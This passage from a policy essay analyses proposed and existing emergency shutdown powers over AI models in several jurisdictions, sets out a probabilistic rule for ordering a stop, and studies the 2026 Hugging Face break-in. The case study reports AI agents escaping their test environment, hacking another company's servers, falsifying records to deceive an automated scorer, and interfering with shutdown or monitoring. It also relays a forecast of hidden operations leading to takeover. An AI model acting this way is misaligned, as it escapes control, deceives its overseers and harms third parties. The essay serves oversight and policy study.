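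The company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal, so the model could be off for a week before the petition was resolved. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. Federal courts can normally suspend an agency's order while they consider a case, and nothing in the bill appears to prevent that. Hospitals and small businesses that lost the service might suffer most, but they would have no right to petition under the bill.

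The order has no end date. The bill also sets no conditions for restarting a model, so it lacks a basic feature of a break-the-glass power. Presumably the Secretary could lift an order once the company had fixed the fault. But if the repair took three months, both deadlines for challenging the order would be long past, and the company would depend on the Secretary's goodwill. A simple remedy would be to require the Secretary to renew the order every two weeks and give reasons each time.

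The bill also provides for little outside review. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline, and it exempts from freedom-of-information laws the non-public information that companies submit. Some secrecy is necessary, since a description of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat the escape. Still, the public could learn little more than that a widely used model had been shut down.

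Most violations would carry a fine of up to $2 million a day, but violating the emergency provisions, such as by ignoring an order, could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day. The higher fine would be ruinous for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, which takes in about $1.4 million a day from its AI. But a company earning $40 billion a year takes in about $110 million a day, and it could pay the maximum and still profit from leaving its model on. The department would also have to hold a hearing before imposing any fine. Because a company that defies a judge risks much more than a fine, the department's power to ask the Attorney General to go to court would probably be more useful in a real emergency.

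PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*, an entry in an online bill tracker, lists the House bill, H.R. 9917, as still in committee. Lieu told CNBC in August that Congress had to pass it this year, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. With so little time left, its sponsors will probably have to start again.

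Lieu's office cites a survey by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters favoured requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. That result supports the first half of the bill, which requires companies to have a shutdown switch. People may feel differently about giving a cabinet secretary the right to use it, particularly one from the party they vote against.

### Other bills in Congress

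Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced the AI Emergency Button Act on September 24. In the announcement carried by Targeted News Service, Kean said the bill would require AI developers to install an emergency kill switch, and that humans must remain in control. His description does not mention giving officials the legal right to order its use.

On November 19, Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary aimed at corporate risk managers, the act would require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. It would also create a targeted emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This trigger would cover a model that can help make a virus but has not yet done so, but it lacks the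 fairly specific list in Lieu's bill. Bureau of AI objects that "serious and immediate danger" is a matter of judgement, not measurement, so whoever holds the power would have to work out what it means under pressure.

A revised version of a third proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would penalise companies for near misses, expand incident reporting to include deception by models, and set up an Office of AI Security. An office with permanent staff might do more for emergency stops than granting more authority, because the Secretary of Homeland Security would need people who can interpret a model's logs within hours.

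Frazier argues that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when. This is too harsh on Lieu's bill, which names the official and lists the actions. But it is a fair criticism of the bill's trigger, which is so broad that it covers minor misbehaviour, yet too narrow to cover a dangerous capability.

### California's second attempt

California came close to requiring a shutdown mechanism in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Before training began, the developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which included halting training and any copies of the model under its control. It would also have needed to write down when it would do so. No state official could have ordered a shutdown directly, but the attorney general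 could have asked a court to intervene.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, as eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* recounts. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and so might give the public a false sense of security. The same objection applies to the $100 million threshold in Lieu's bill. A group of experts then drafted a policy report for the state, and in 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but contains no shutdown power.

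After the Hugging Face break-in, Newsom went further with an executive order on September 18, 2026, which gave a panel of experts two months to recommend changes to state law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) lists ideas for the panel to consider, including a kill switch for frontier models, which an outside body would test on an ongoing basis, and independent inspectors inside AI companies. The order also sped up two new laws, one on independent organisations that check AI systems for safety and one creating a register of AI auditors. It did not give anyone the right to shut down a model, and a governor probably could not create such a right without the legislature.

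The recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop procedures for shutting down their models, outsiders would verify these procedures, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost, adds that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

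Treating the state as a backstop has clear advantages, because the company's engineers know the system best and will usually want to stop it too. But a company will rarely refuse outright. It is more likely to say that it is still investigating or has already contained the problem, and officials would have to decide whether that amounts to refusing. The law would need a deadline after which delay counts as a refusal.

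Speed depends even more on when officials find out. Companies in California now have 15 days to report most serious safety incidents. The panel would cut this to 48 hours, and Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) notes that companies would still have to report imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours. Lieu's bill would let a company wait 15 days after learning of an incident. In that time, an agent can copy itself or steal many passwords. An emergency power with that deadline would mostly be useful for investigations, unless the government learned of the danger from someone else.

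The panel also wants independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, which would give officials better evidence than the company's word. The value of this testing depends on who pays the testers. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The panel suggests that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies instead of letting companies choose. This is a sensible idea and could go ahead even without the shutdown power.

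The most unusual recommendation is a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human input. A cap could apply before any incident and might stay in place for years, so it is closer to non-development than to an emergency stop. It would be difficult to write because developers already use AI for much of their programming, and no obvious line separates a helpful coding tool from a system designing its own replacement. The panel also recommends that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. The state could then limit that amount, though a company that made its automated research more efficient could do more of it under the same cap.

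It isn't obvious that a state should hold such powers. A shutdown order from California to a company in San Francisco would cut off users in Ohio and Germany, who can't vote in California. Companies would probably challenge the order, arguing that the US Constitution limits a state's power to regulate national commerce. Congress could also override California's law, though Bureau of AI reports that the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act would both set minimum requirements that states could add to. The practical case for California holding these powers is that many of the leading companies are there and Congress has passed nothing.

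None of the recommendations is law. Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority" into law. Anthropic gave a more limited endorsement, welcoming the report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation. For now, the state can go to court after harm occurs, as Attorney General Rob Bonta did in November when he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

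### The British amendment

In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the UK Parliament. The amendment would have let a minister shut down an AI system, or the data centre running it, if it posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported it, including some Conservatives, and that the campaign group ControlAI backed it.

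The American proposals would mostly let the government give orders to developers, whereas this one covered data centres. That would help if a criminal gang were running a stolen or open-weight model on rented British servers, because the developer couldn't stop it. But a data centre usually has many customers, so cutting its power to stop one of them might also shut down computer systems used by a bank or a hospital. The minister would also need to know which machines the dangerous model was using.

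The amendment would have required data-centre operators to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. These exercises, which Lieu's bill lacks, may be the amendment's best idea. They let operators find out before a real emergency who fails to answer the telephone at night and which services stop working unexpectedly. After a shutdown, an operator would have had to fix the problem and set up monitoring before resuming work.

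The minister was to give as much notice as possible, so that the operator could challenge the decision in the High Court. Notice protects a company from an arbitrary order, but it also delays the shutdown. If an AI agent is copying itself to other servers, even an hour's delay may be too long. In the worst cases, "as much as possible" could mean no notice at all, and the court would then hear the challenge only after the shutdown.

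The government rejected the idea in September. Hale (2026) objected in the headline of a TechRadar article, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, that a British switch would not protect Britain from superintelligent systems created in the United States. This objection is true but incomplete. A minister in London cannot order a data centre in Texas to close, and American companies build most of the leading models that British people use.

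But the objection applies to only part of the case for the power. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, had argued that the power would help if someone misused a British data centre to launch cyberattacks. That danger does not depend on where superintelligence is built. The objection would also count against almost any national AI safety law, since few dangers from AI stay within one country. A stronger reason for caution would be the damage from a mistaken shutdown, which calls for a narrower power and more drills.

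### The European Union's recall power

The European Union has the clearest legal shutdown power in force outside China. Under the AI Act, which became law in 2024, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has been able to use this power since August 2, 2026, and it enforces the rules for these models through its AI Office.

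The Commission may act where it is "necessary and appropriate", so it need not wait for an accident. It can first demand documents and conduct its own evaluation of the model, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a risk. The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's 2024 threshold. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about such a risk, the Commission can also require the provider to reduce it, a milder step than a recall. A provider that ignores these measures faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company earning $40 billion a year, 3 percent is $1.2 billion, equal to 60 days of the maximum fine under Lieu's bill.

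The Commission would normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before imposing a measure, but it can skip this step in urgent cases. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The procedure resembles an ordinary product recall. Nobody knows how quickly the AI Office could act in an urgent case, and the Act does not require companies to build or rehearse a shutdown mechanism for one.

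The Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A European official could therefore withdraw a chatbot from sale but might have no power over an experimental agent that escaped from a laboratory. Recalling an open-weight model would also achieve little once people have downloaded it. Since the power concerns the European market, an American company could comply by blocking European users and keep operating elsewhere.

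### China's four phases

China's rules give officials broad discretion and give companies detailed instructions. In 2025 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published guidance on how generative AI providers should handle emergencies. It sorts incidents by type and severity and divides the response into four phases. In preparation, a company writes plans, assigns responsibilities and runs drills. It then monitors its service and issues warnings. Once an incident begins, it contains the damage and reports to the authorities. Afterwards it investigates the cause and improves its plans.

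Three of the four phases come before or after the emergency, which is roughly the right balance. American proposals contain much less about the work between incidents. But the guidance is recommended practice, not law, and much of it concerns familiar problems such as illegal content, leaked data and attacks on the service. It would be harder to apply to a model that conceals its intentions from its operators.

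The legal force comes from other rules. Under Chinese measures that took effect in August 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it and report to the authorities. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it breaks the measures and refuses to correct the problem, or if the case is serious. China's cybersecurity law also lets the government temporarily limit network communications in a particular area during a major threat to public security, if the State Council, the national cabinet, approves. Like the EU's Act, the 2023 measures do not cover research that a company has not offered to the public.

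A Chinese regulator could probably get a service offline faster than an American regulator could, because companies in China rarely defy an official instruction, even an informal one. The discretion this gives officials also makes the power easy to abuse. The authorities already use the same powers to suppress political speech, and a company that appeals against a suspension has little hope of winning if senior officials want the service closed.

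### The powers compared

The table compares these powers with SB 1047, the only measure listed that would have required a developer to be able to halt its own training runs.

| Power | Holder | Trigger | Measures | Review | Legal status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | The developer; the attorney general through a court | Conditions in the developer's own safety plan | Full shutdown, including training | Courts | Vetoed in September 2024 |
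| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | US Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident "has occurred" outside testing | Proportionate action, up to shutdown | Petition within 48 hours, which does not suspend the order; appeals court; report to Congress | In committee; lapses on January 3, 2027 |
| California's 2026 recommendations | The state | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | Immediate shutdown; separately, a cap on recursive self-improvement | Outside verification of shutdown procedures | Recommendations only |
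| UK amendment | A government minister | Catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security | Shutdown of AI systems or data centres | High Court challenge | Rejected by the government in September 2026 |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Where "necessary and appropriate" | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Right to respond, except in urgent cases; EU courts | In force; usable since August 2, 2026 |
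| China's rules and guidance | Regulators; the State Council for network limits | Refusal to correct a violation, or a serious case | Suspension of a service; temporary network limits | Company's own investigation; administrative appeal | 2023 measures binding; four-phase guidance voluntary |

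## What evidence would justify an emergency stop

The European Commission may recall a model where it is "necessary and appropriate", and Lieu's bill would allow any "proportionate" action. Under either standard, the official who holds the power must still make the hardest judgement, which is how much evidence is enough when, for example, two teams of engineers disagree about a log. The answer depends mostly on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

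### Five conditions for drastic action

The ethics of war and the law of self-defence both set conditions for harming some people to protect others. An emergency stop also harms people who have done nothing wrong, so five similar conditions suit it.

The danger must be grave, meaning it threatens many lives, essential services or something irreplaceable. A chatbot that invents court cases does not meet this condition. It causes trouble for lawyers and their clients, but judges can fine the lawyers and the clients can sue.

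The need for a stop must also be urgent, meaning that serious harm is likely before ordinary procedures could deal with it. Suppose researchers found that pupils who had used an AI tutor for three years wrote noticeably worse than others. That could be serious for a whole generation, but a government would have time to commission more studies and pass a law.

Necessity means that no milder measure would work in the time available. If a fraud ring uses a model through forty known accounts, the developer can suspend those accounts and leave everyone else alone. But suspending accounts won't stop the fraud if the ring opens new ones faster than the developer can find them.

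To be proportionate, an emergency stop must prevent more harm than it causes. A model might have a fault that engineers cannot isolate and that might cause one or two fatal errors over a weekend. If the same model runs ambulance dispatch in several cities, switching it off could kill more people than the fault would. A shutdown would then be wrong, even though the danger is grave and urgent and nothing milder is available.

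Finally, a stop needs a reasonable chance of success. A stop order issued to the developer of an open-weight model after a million people have downloaded it would cut off the developer's honest customers but leave a criminal's copy running. Success need not be likely, though, because even a one-in-five chance of preventing an epidemic would be well worth having.

The conditions for an emergency stop trade off against one another. A graver danger can justify acting on weaker evidence or with a lower chance of success, and an official who required separate proof of each condition would hardly ever act.

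### Harm, test results and forecasts

A trigger has to define these conditions in terms of something an official can observe. It can be based on harm that has already happened, a dangerous capability found in tests, or a forecast of danger.

Harm is the easiest trigger for a court to verify. But a harm trigger cannot protect the first victims, and it is useful only if the stop would prevent further harm. It may also be the only trigger that politicians take seriously. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that governments may need an actual emergency before they worry enough to consider restricting dangerous AI. Events in the summer of 2026 support this. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the Hugging Face break-in had spurred lawmakers to push for stricter rules, and Lieu and Moran introduced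 their bill two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in.

A capability trigger applies when tests show that a model could do grave harm, before it has done any. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) proposes using such tests in the early stages of China's emergency system, so that a model crossing a set threshold serves as an early warning. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) calls such thresholds "tripwire capabilities" and proposes halting development or deployment when a model reaches one, until effective safeguards are in place.

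Tests can give weeks or months of notice, but they show what a model can do under test conditions, not what people will do with it. People also argue about the results, and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) warns that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block action, as it has in climate negotiations. Developers' published thresholds differ substantially, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. The evidence against Fable 5, one of the two Anthropic models withdrawn in June 2026, is still disputed.

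A forecast gives a government the most time to act, but it is the least certain kind of evidence. For example, a regulator might see test scores rising and conclude that next year's model will be able to disable a power grid. Two honest experts can give probabilities for this that differ a hundredfold, and a judge has almost nothing to check the forecast against. If the government acts and no disaster follows, nobody can show whether the forecast was right.

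Waiting for stronger evidence leaves less time to act. Suppose that in January, forecasters predict that a model in training will be able to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. In June, tests confirm it. In September, somebody releases the virus. An official who waits until September will be certain of the danger but too late to prevent the release, while one who acts in January has eight months to spare but may be acting on a one-in-twenty chance. Stopping also becomes more disruptive over the year. In January it delays some researchers, but by September it cuts off millions of users, including hospitals. Early evidence doesn't need to be as strong, because acting on it disrupts less.

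A larger stop should probably require more evidence. Under the protocol in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, any staff member worried about an imminent and extreme danger could start a short halt, and longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. Before training resumed, the technical teams would have to make an evidence-based case to the board that resuming was safe.

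A duty to report an incident isn't a trigger in this sense, because it doesn't give anyone the authority to interrupt the model. *The Law of Stop* (2026) makes this point about the laws in California and New York.

### A rule for deciding

A simple calculation can show how much evidence a particular stop needs. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, and L the loss if it is real and nobody prevents it. Let q be the chance that the stop works, and C the harm from stopping, which occurs whether or not the danger was real. L and C must be in the same unit, such as dollars or lives.

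On average, the stop prevents a loss of p × q × L. It is worth ordering when that exceeds C, which gives the rule:

**Stop when p > C / (q × L).**

To use invented numbers, if stopping does 1 unit of harm, the disaster would do 100, and the stop has an even chance of working, the threshold is 1 / (0.5 × 100), or a 2 percent chance of disaster. An official who thought a model was 97 percent likely to be harmless should still switch it off, because the remaining 3 percent is above the threshold.

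People evacuate buildings on similar odds. The threshold is low because the disaster would be a hundred times worse than the stop, but it changes greatly with the other numbers. If thieves already have the weights and the stop has only a 5 percent chance of working, the threshold rises to 20 percent. If the stop only pauses an internal test and so does a hundredth as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.02 percent, or one in 5,000. The same ambiguous log might therefore justify pausing a test at once but not withdrawing a product.

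The rule covers gravity, proportion and the chance of success, but it compares stopping only with doing nothing. Suppose a milder measure, such as limiting the model to vetted users, costs 0.1 and works 40 percent of the time. It is better than doing nothing once p exceeds 0.25 percent. A full stop would add ten percentage points to the chance of success for an extra cost of 0.9, so it becomes the better choice only when p exceeds 0.9 / (0.1 × 100), or 9 percent, up from 2 percent when the only alternative was doing nothing. Many people who accept that the danger could be real but oppose shutdowns are, in effect, saying that such milder measures exist.

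### Why most stops would be mistaken

The chance that a danger is real usually has to come from some kind of alarm, such as a monitoring program or a team of testers. Suppose an alarm catches 90 percent of real emergencies and sounds falsely on only 1 percent of safe days, and that there is one emergency per 1,000 days. These numbers are invented too. Over 100,000 days, the results would be:

| | Alarm sounds | No alarm | Total days |
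|---|---|---|---|
| Real emergency | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe day | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real emergencies, so any given alarm has about an 8 percent chance of being right. Doctors see the same effect when they screen mostly healthy people for a rare disease. Even an accurate test produces more false positives than true ones, because so many of the people tested are healthy.

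Since 8 percent is above the 2 percent threshold, the holder should stop every time, even though about eleven in twelve stops would be mistaken. Over 1,000 days, the holder would order about eleven stops, which would cause a total loss of 11 and prevent an average loss of 45.

A review should follow any use of a break-the-glass power. Reviewers should ask whether the evidence available at the time was strong enough, and whether the alarm's record over many uses matches what its designers promised. A false alarm doesn't by itself show that the official made a mistake, and an official who expects punishment for every false alarm will wait for certainty and miss a real emergency.

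If a second, equally accurate alarm made its errors independently of the first, the chance of a real emergency when both sounded would rise to about 89 percent. Requiring both would miss a few more emergencies but almost eliminate false alarms, and if the second check took no time, the holder would do better to require it. In practice it might take a day, while the agent copied itself elsewhere. With these numbers, if the delay cut the stop's chance of working from 50 percent to below about 43 percent, the holder would do better to act on the first alarm alone. Real checks are also rarely independent, since two teams reading the same faulty log can easily make the same mistake.

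### Three difficulties with the rule

Some losses are permanent, and no later success can make up for them. If such a loss would be a million times as great as the harm from stopping a model, and stopping has an even chance of preventing it, then a stop would be justified whenever the probability of the loss exceeded one in 500,000. By that standard, almost any worrying forecast would justify shutting down almost anything. The reasoning is partly right, because people can still choose to restart a model after a short stop, but they cannot bring back the dead.

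But at such tiny probabilities, the official also has to consider the chance that the stop itself causes the catastrophe. It might give the lead to a less careful company, or take away tools that defenders need. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives a small example. When the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it had to use an open-weight model on its own machines. A shutdown of the commercial models would have had the same effect. If the danger has a one-in-100,000 chance of being real, an equal chance that the stop causes it is enough to reverse the answer. Irreversibility is a good reason to act on weaker evidence, but not on evidence so weak that nobody can say which choice is safer.

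Nobody knows the probabilities well, either. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from millions of houses, but AI disasters have no such record. The rule can still help if the official works with a range. If all serious estimates fall on the same side of the threshold, the disagreement among them doesn't affect the decision. If estimates run from 0.5 to 10 percent and the threshold is 2 percent, the rule can't settle the decision. A short halt to gather evidence is then attractive, because it causes little disruption and so a lower probability of disaster is enough to justify it. Setting probabilities aside and simply avoiding the worst possible outcome, as some people would, would mean prohibiting nearly every powerful technology, including many that prevent disasters.

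In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra without waiting for proof that the model had critical hacking capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said only that the company "cannot rule out" such capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking concerns. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that further tests confirmed the finding on September 1. If the tests had contradicted it, the company would have lost a few weeks on part of its work. "Cannot rule out" was a sensible standard for a developer's partial pause, but it would be a poor one for a government shutdown, since nobody can rule out much about a new model.

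Repeated false alarms can also make later stops more costly and less likely to work, which the rule misses because it counts the cost of each stop separately. The imaginary alarm above would shut down a model about four times a year. After the second or third time, hospitals might switch to a less careful supplier, engineers might look for ways around the order, and a legislature might repeal the power. If this doubled the cost of a stop and halved its chance of working, the threshold would rise from 2 percent to 8 percent, and an alarm that was right 8 percent of the time would barely justify a stop.

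Many more false alarms are acceptable when a stop is small. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI warns customers that its monitors will occasionally interrupt legitimate work, and some users will be able to review the flagged action and continue. An interruption that delays someone by two minutes can be wrong most of the time without doing much damage. Before ordering a national shutdown, whoever holds the emergency power should have a far more reliable alarm or have already tried the smaller measures.

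### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, also took part. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were trying to do well on the test, and no human had told them to attack anyone.

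Most of these dates come from OpenAI's own account:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an internal outage, makes repairs, and resumes testing within days |
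| July 11 | Agents begin running code on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring raises another alert, and staff begin stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI makes its role public |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs |
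| November 16 | California sues OpenAI |

Hugging Face at first reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and it found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public. The technical report revealed a more extensive intrusion. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken complete control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

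OpenAI (2026) also found that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. The company says its customers' data and its products were unaffected. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, thought the immediate consequences were limited but that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm.

OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" on July 21. By August 26 it was describing it as a "warning shot" for the company and the world, which slightly understates a break-in that succeeded. OpenAI said the incident showed that capable agents could get around technical controls and take dangerous actions nobody had directed.

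California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's nonprofit and its business for public nuisance and unfair competition. He asked the court to impose penalties and order OpenAI to change its practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

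CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation by withholding details of other incidents. OpenAI responded that the complaint "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That is a fair point about the industry, but it doesn't address the charge that OpenAI ignored its own warnings.

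### When each trigger would have applied

A trigger based on harm would have applied on July 11, but nobody knew enough to use it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days but did not know which company to call. OpenAI could have stopped its agents but did not connect them to the attack until July 20, after Hugging Face had contained the damage. Stopping them was still worthwhile, because they had moved on to OpenAI's own network. A trigger that required ten deaths or $100 million in damage would not have applied, judging by the harm made public so far.

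The usefulness of a capability trigger depends heavily on its threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has a "high" level for hacking, below the "critical" one. OpenAI released the first model that it treated as high in February 2026, so a trigger at that level would have applied five months before the attack, which is far too early, and halted products in wide commercial use. A trigger at the critical level would have been too late, because OpenAI first suspected a critical capability on August 7, nearly four weeks after the attack began, and in Astra, which had nothing to do with the attack.

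The agents also escaped during a test meant to measure how dangerous they were. A developer that waits for the result before tightening security leaves the test itself, the riskiest moment, unprotected. The precautions for a test should match the most capable model the developer might plausibly have, and the developer can then use the result to judge whether the model needs them.

The best opportunity came earlier, during testing. If agents reach the internet without permission, their test environment doesn't contain them, whatever their score. OpenAI's staff saw this happen in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. The alert on June 27 gave them another chance. Pausing one internal test would have done very little harm, so by the rule the responders should have stopped it unless they were almost certain it was harmless. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals should have led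 to an earlier response.

The staff had reasons at the time to think such behaviour was routine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. If OpenAI had paused a test at each of its 80 or so losses of control, most of the pauses would have prevented nothing serious. But 80 short pauses would probably have disrupted OpenAI's work less than what followed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company suspended a large part of its research after the incident, including a two-week halt to one kind of training for its next models. The company said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

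OpenAI also failed to combine its evidence. The leaders who handled the July 5 investigation did not know about the communication that another team had seen in May. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that emergencies begin on one day in 1,000 and that each of three warning signs is five times as likely in an emergency as on a safe day. One sign alone raises the chance of an emergency to about 0.5 percent, below the 2 percent threshold. All three together, if they are independent, raise it to about 11 percent. If three teams each saw one sign, the company could therefore have enough evidence to justify a drastic stop even though no single team did.

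Outsiders cannot yet check how OpenAI handled those early signs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. The public account of the decisions in May and June therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

A forecast can justify an emergency stop only if it specifies the kind of system, the danger and a date. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A warning that general applies every day, so nobody could use it to decide which test to stop on a particular day.

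The investigation of the Hugging Face attack by METR and Redwood Research, in which Ajeya Cotra took part, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and that 700 of them had worked on the attack. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) predicted that within six months leading agents would probably be capable of keeping a hidden operation running inside an AI company against its wishes. Cotra thought it plausible that this could grow into a takeover of the company and eventually of much more. Measured against the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, the attack felt to Cotra "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. The figure describes the severity of the incident, not the probability of a takeover.

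The prediction is a personal opinion from somebody who admits that, before seeing the evidence, they were wrong about five basic features of the incident. It deserves weight because few outsiders have studied the agents so closely. But it includes no probability that agents would use the new ability, escape notice and then gain control of the company, so it is hard to apply the rule to it. On its own it would not justify withdrawing a model that hospitals rely on, but it does support less disruptive measures, such as stricter isolation during tests and a pause whenever agents break out of them.

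Cotra also doubts there will be another warning this clear. The investigators found that about 7 percent of the transcripts they studied contained false records of what an agent had done. The agents were apparently trying to deceive the test's automatic scorer, but the false records could have misled people too. Future agents might conceal their actions better, and companies might play down what they find. In that case, triggers based on harm or test results could be met too late or never, and officials would have to rely on forecasts much more than a court would like.

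## Whether a shutdown order would stop the system

After an official signs a shutdown order, other people have to carry it out. They must identify the system causing the harm, find the machines it runs on, reach whoever controls those machines, switch the system off, and confirm that it has stopped. If each step has a 90 percent chance of success, independent of the others, the order has about a 59 percent chance of working. That chance is q in the rule for deciding. Somebody also has to keep hospitals and other essential services going, which affects C, the harm from stopping.

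Feldgoise and colleagues, writing in November 2026 for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), list similar questions for officials to answer before they issue an order: where the incident is coming from, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who can carry out that measure and how to contact them, and how to check the result. An official who doesn't know where an incident is coming from may have to choose between doing nothing and shutting down far too much.

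### From signature to effect

In July 2026 Hugging Face could not have told an official which system to stop, because it didn't know whose agents had broken in. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes the same difficulty in an exercise where participants played a White House committee responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who was behind the attack emerged as a key need because it would shape the response to other countries. The government can send an order to an American company, but it may have to ask another government for help if the agents belong to a foreign one.

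Finding the machines is easy when a company runs its own model on its own servers, but much harder when an agent works through computers rented from several providers under different names. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that energy and infrastructure regulation could make large computing sites more visible to governments. A register of such sites, with a phone number staffed at night, would be cheap and could save hours. It would still miss a few powerful machines in an ordinary office.

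The person in control of the machines may then refuse. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies are reluctant to switch off a source of revenue and have found reasons to dismiss earlier warning signs. This is a good reason not to rely on voluntary stops, but a weaker reason to expect companies to defy a legal order. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of receiving such an order in June, though a small hosting company abroad might not reply to one.

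Switching the system off is often the easiest step. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist, told Hall that cutting power to a company's servers or disconnecting them from the network may be enough, and that local measures could have dealt with the incidents seen so far. But some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down or monitor them, so the people carrying out an order need a method that doesn't depend on any computer the model can reach, such as having a technician unplug a cable.

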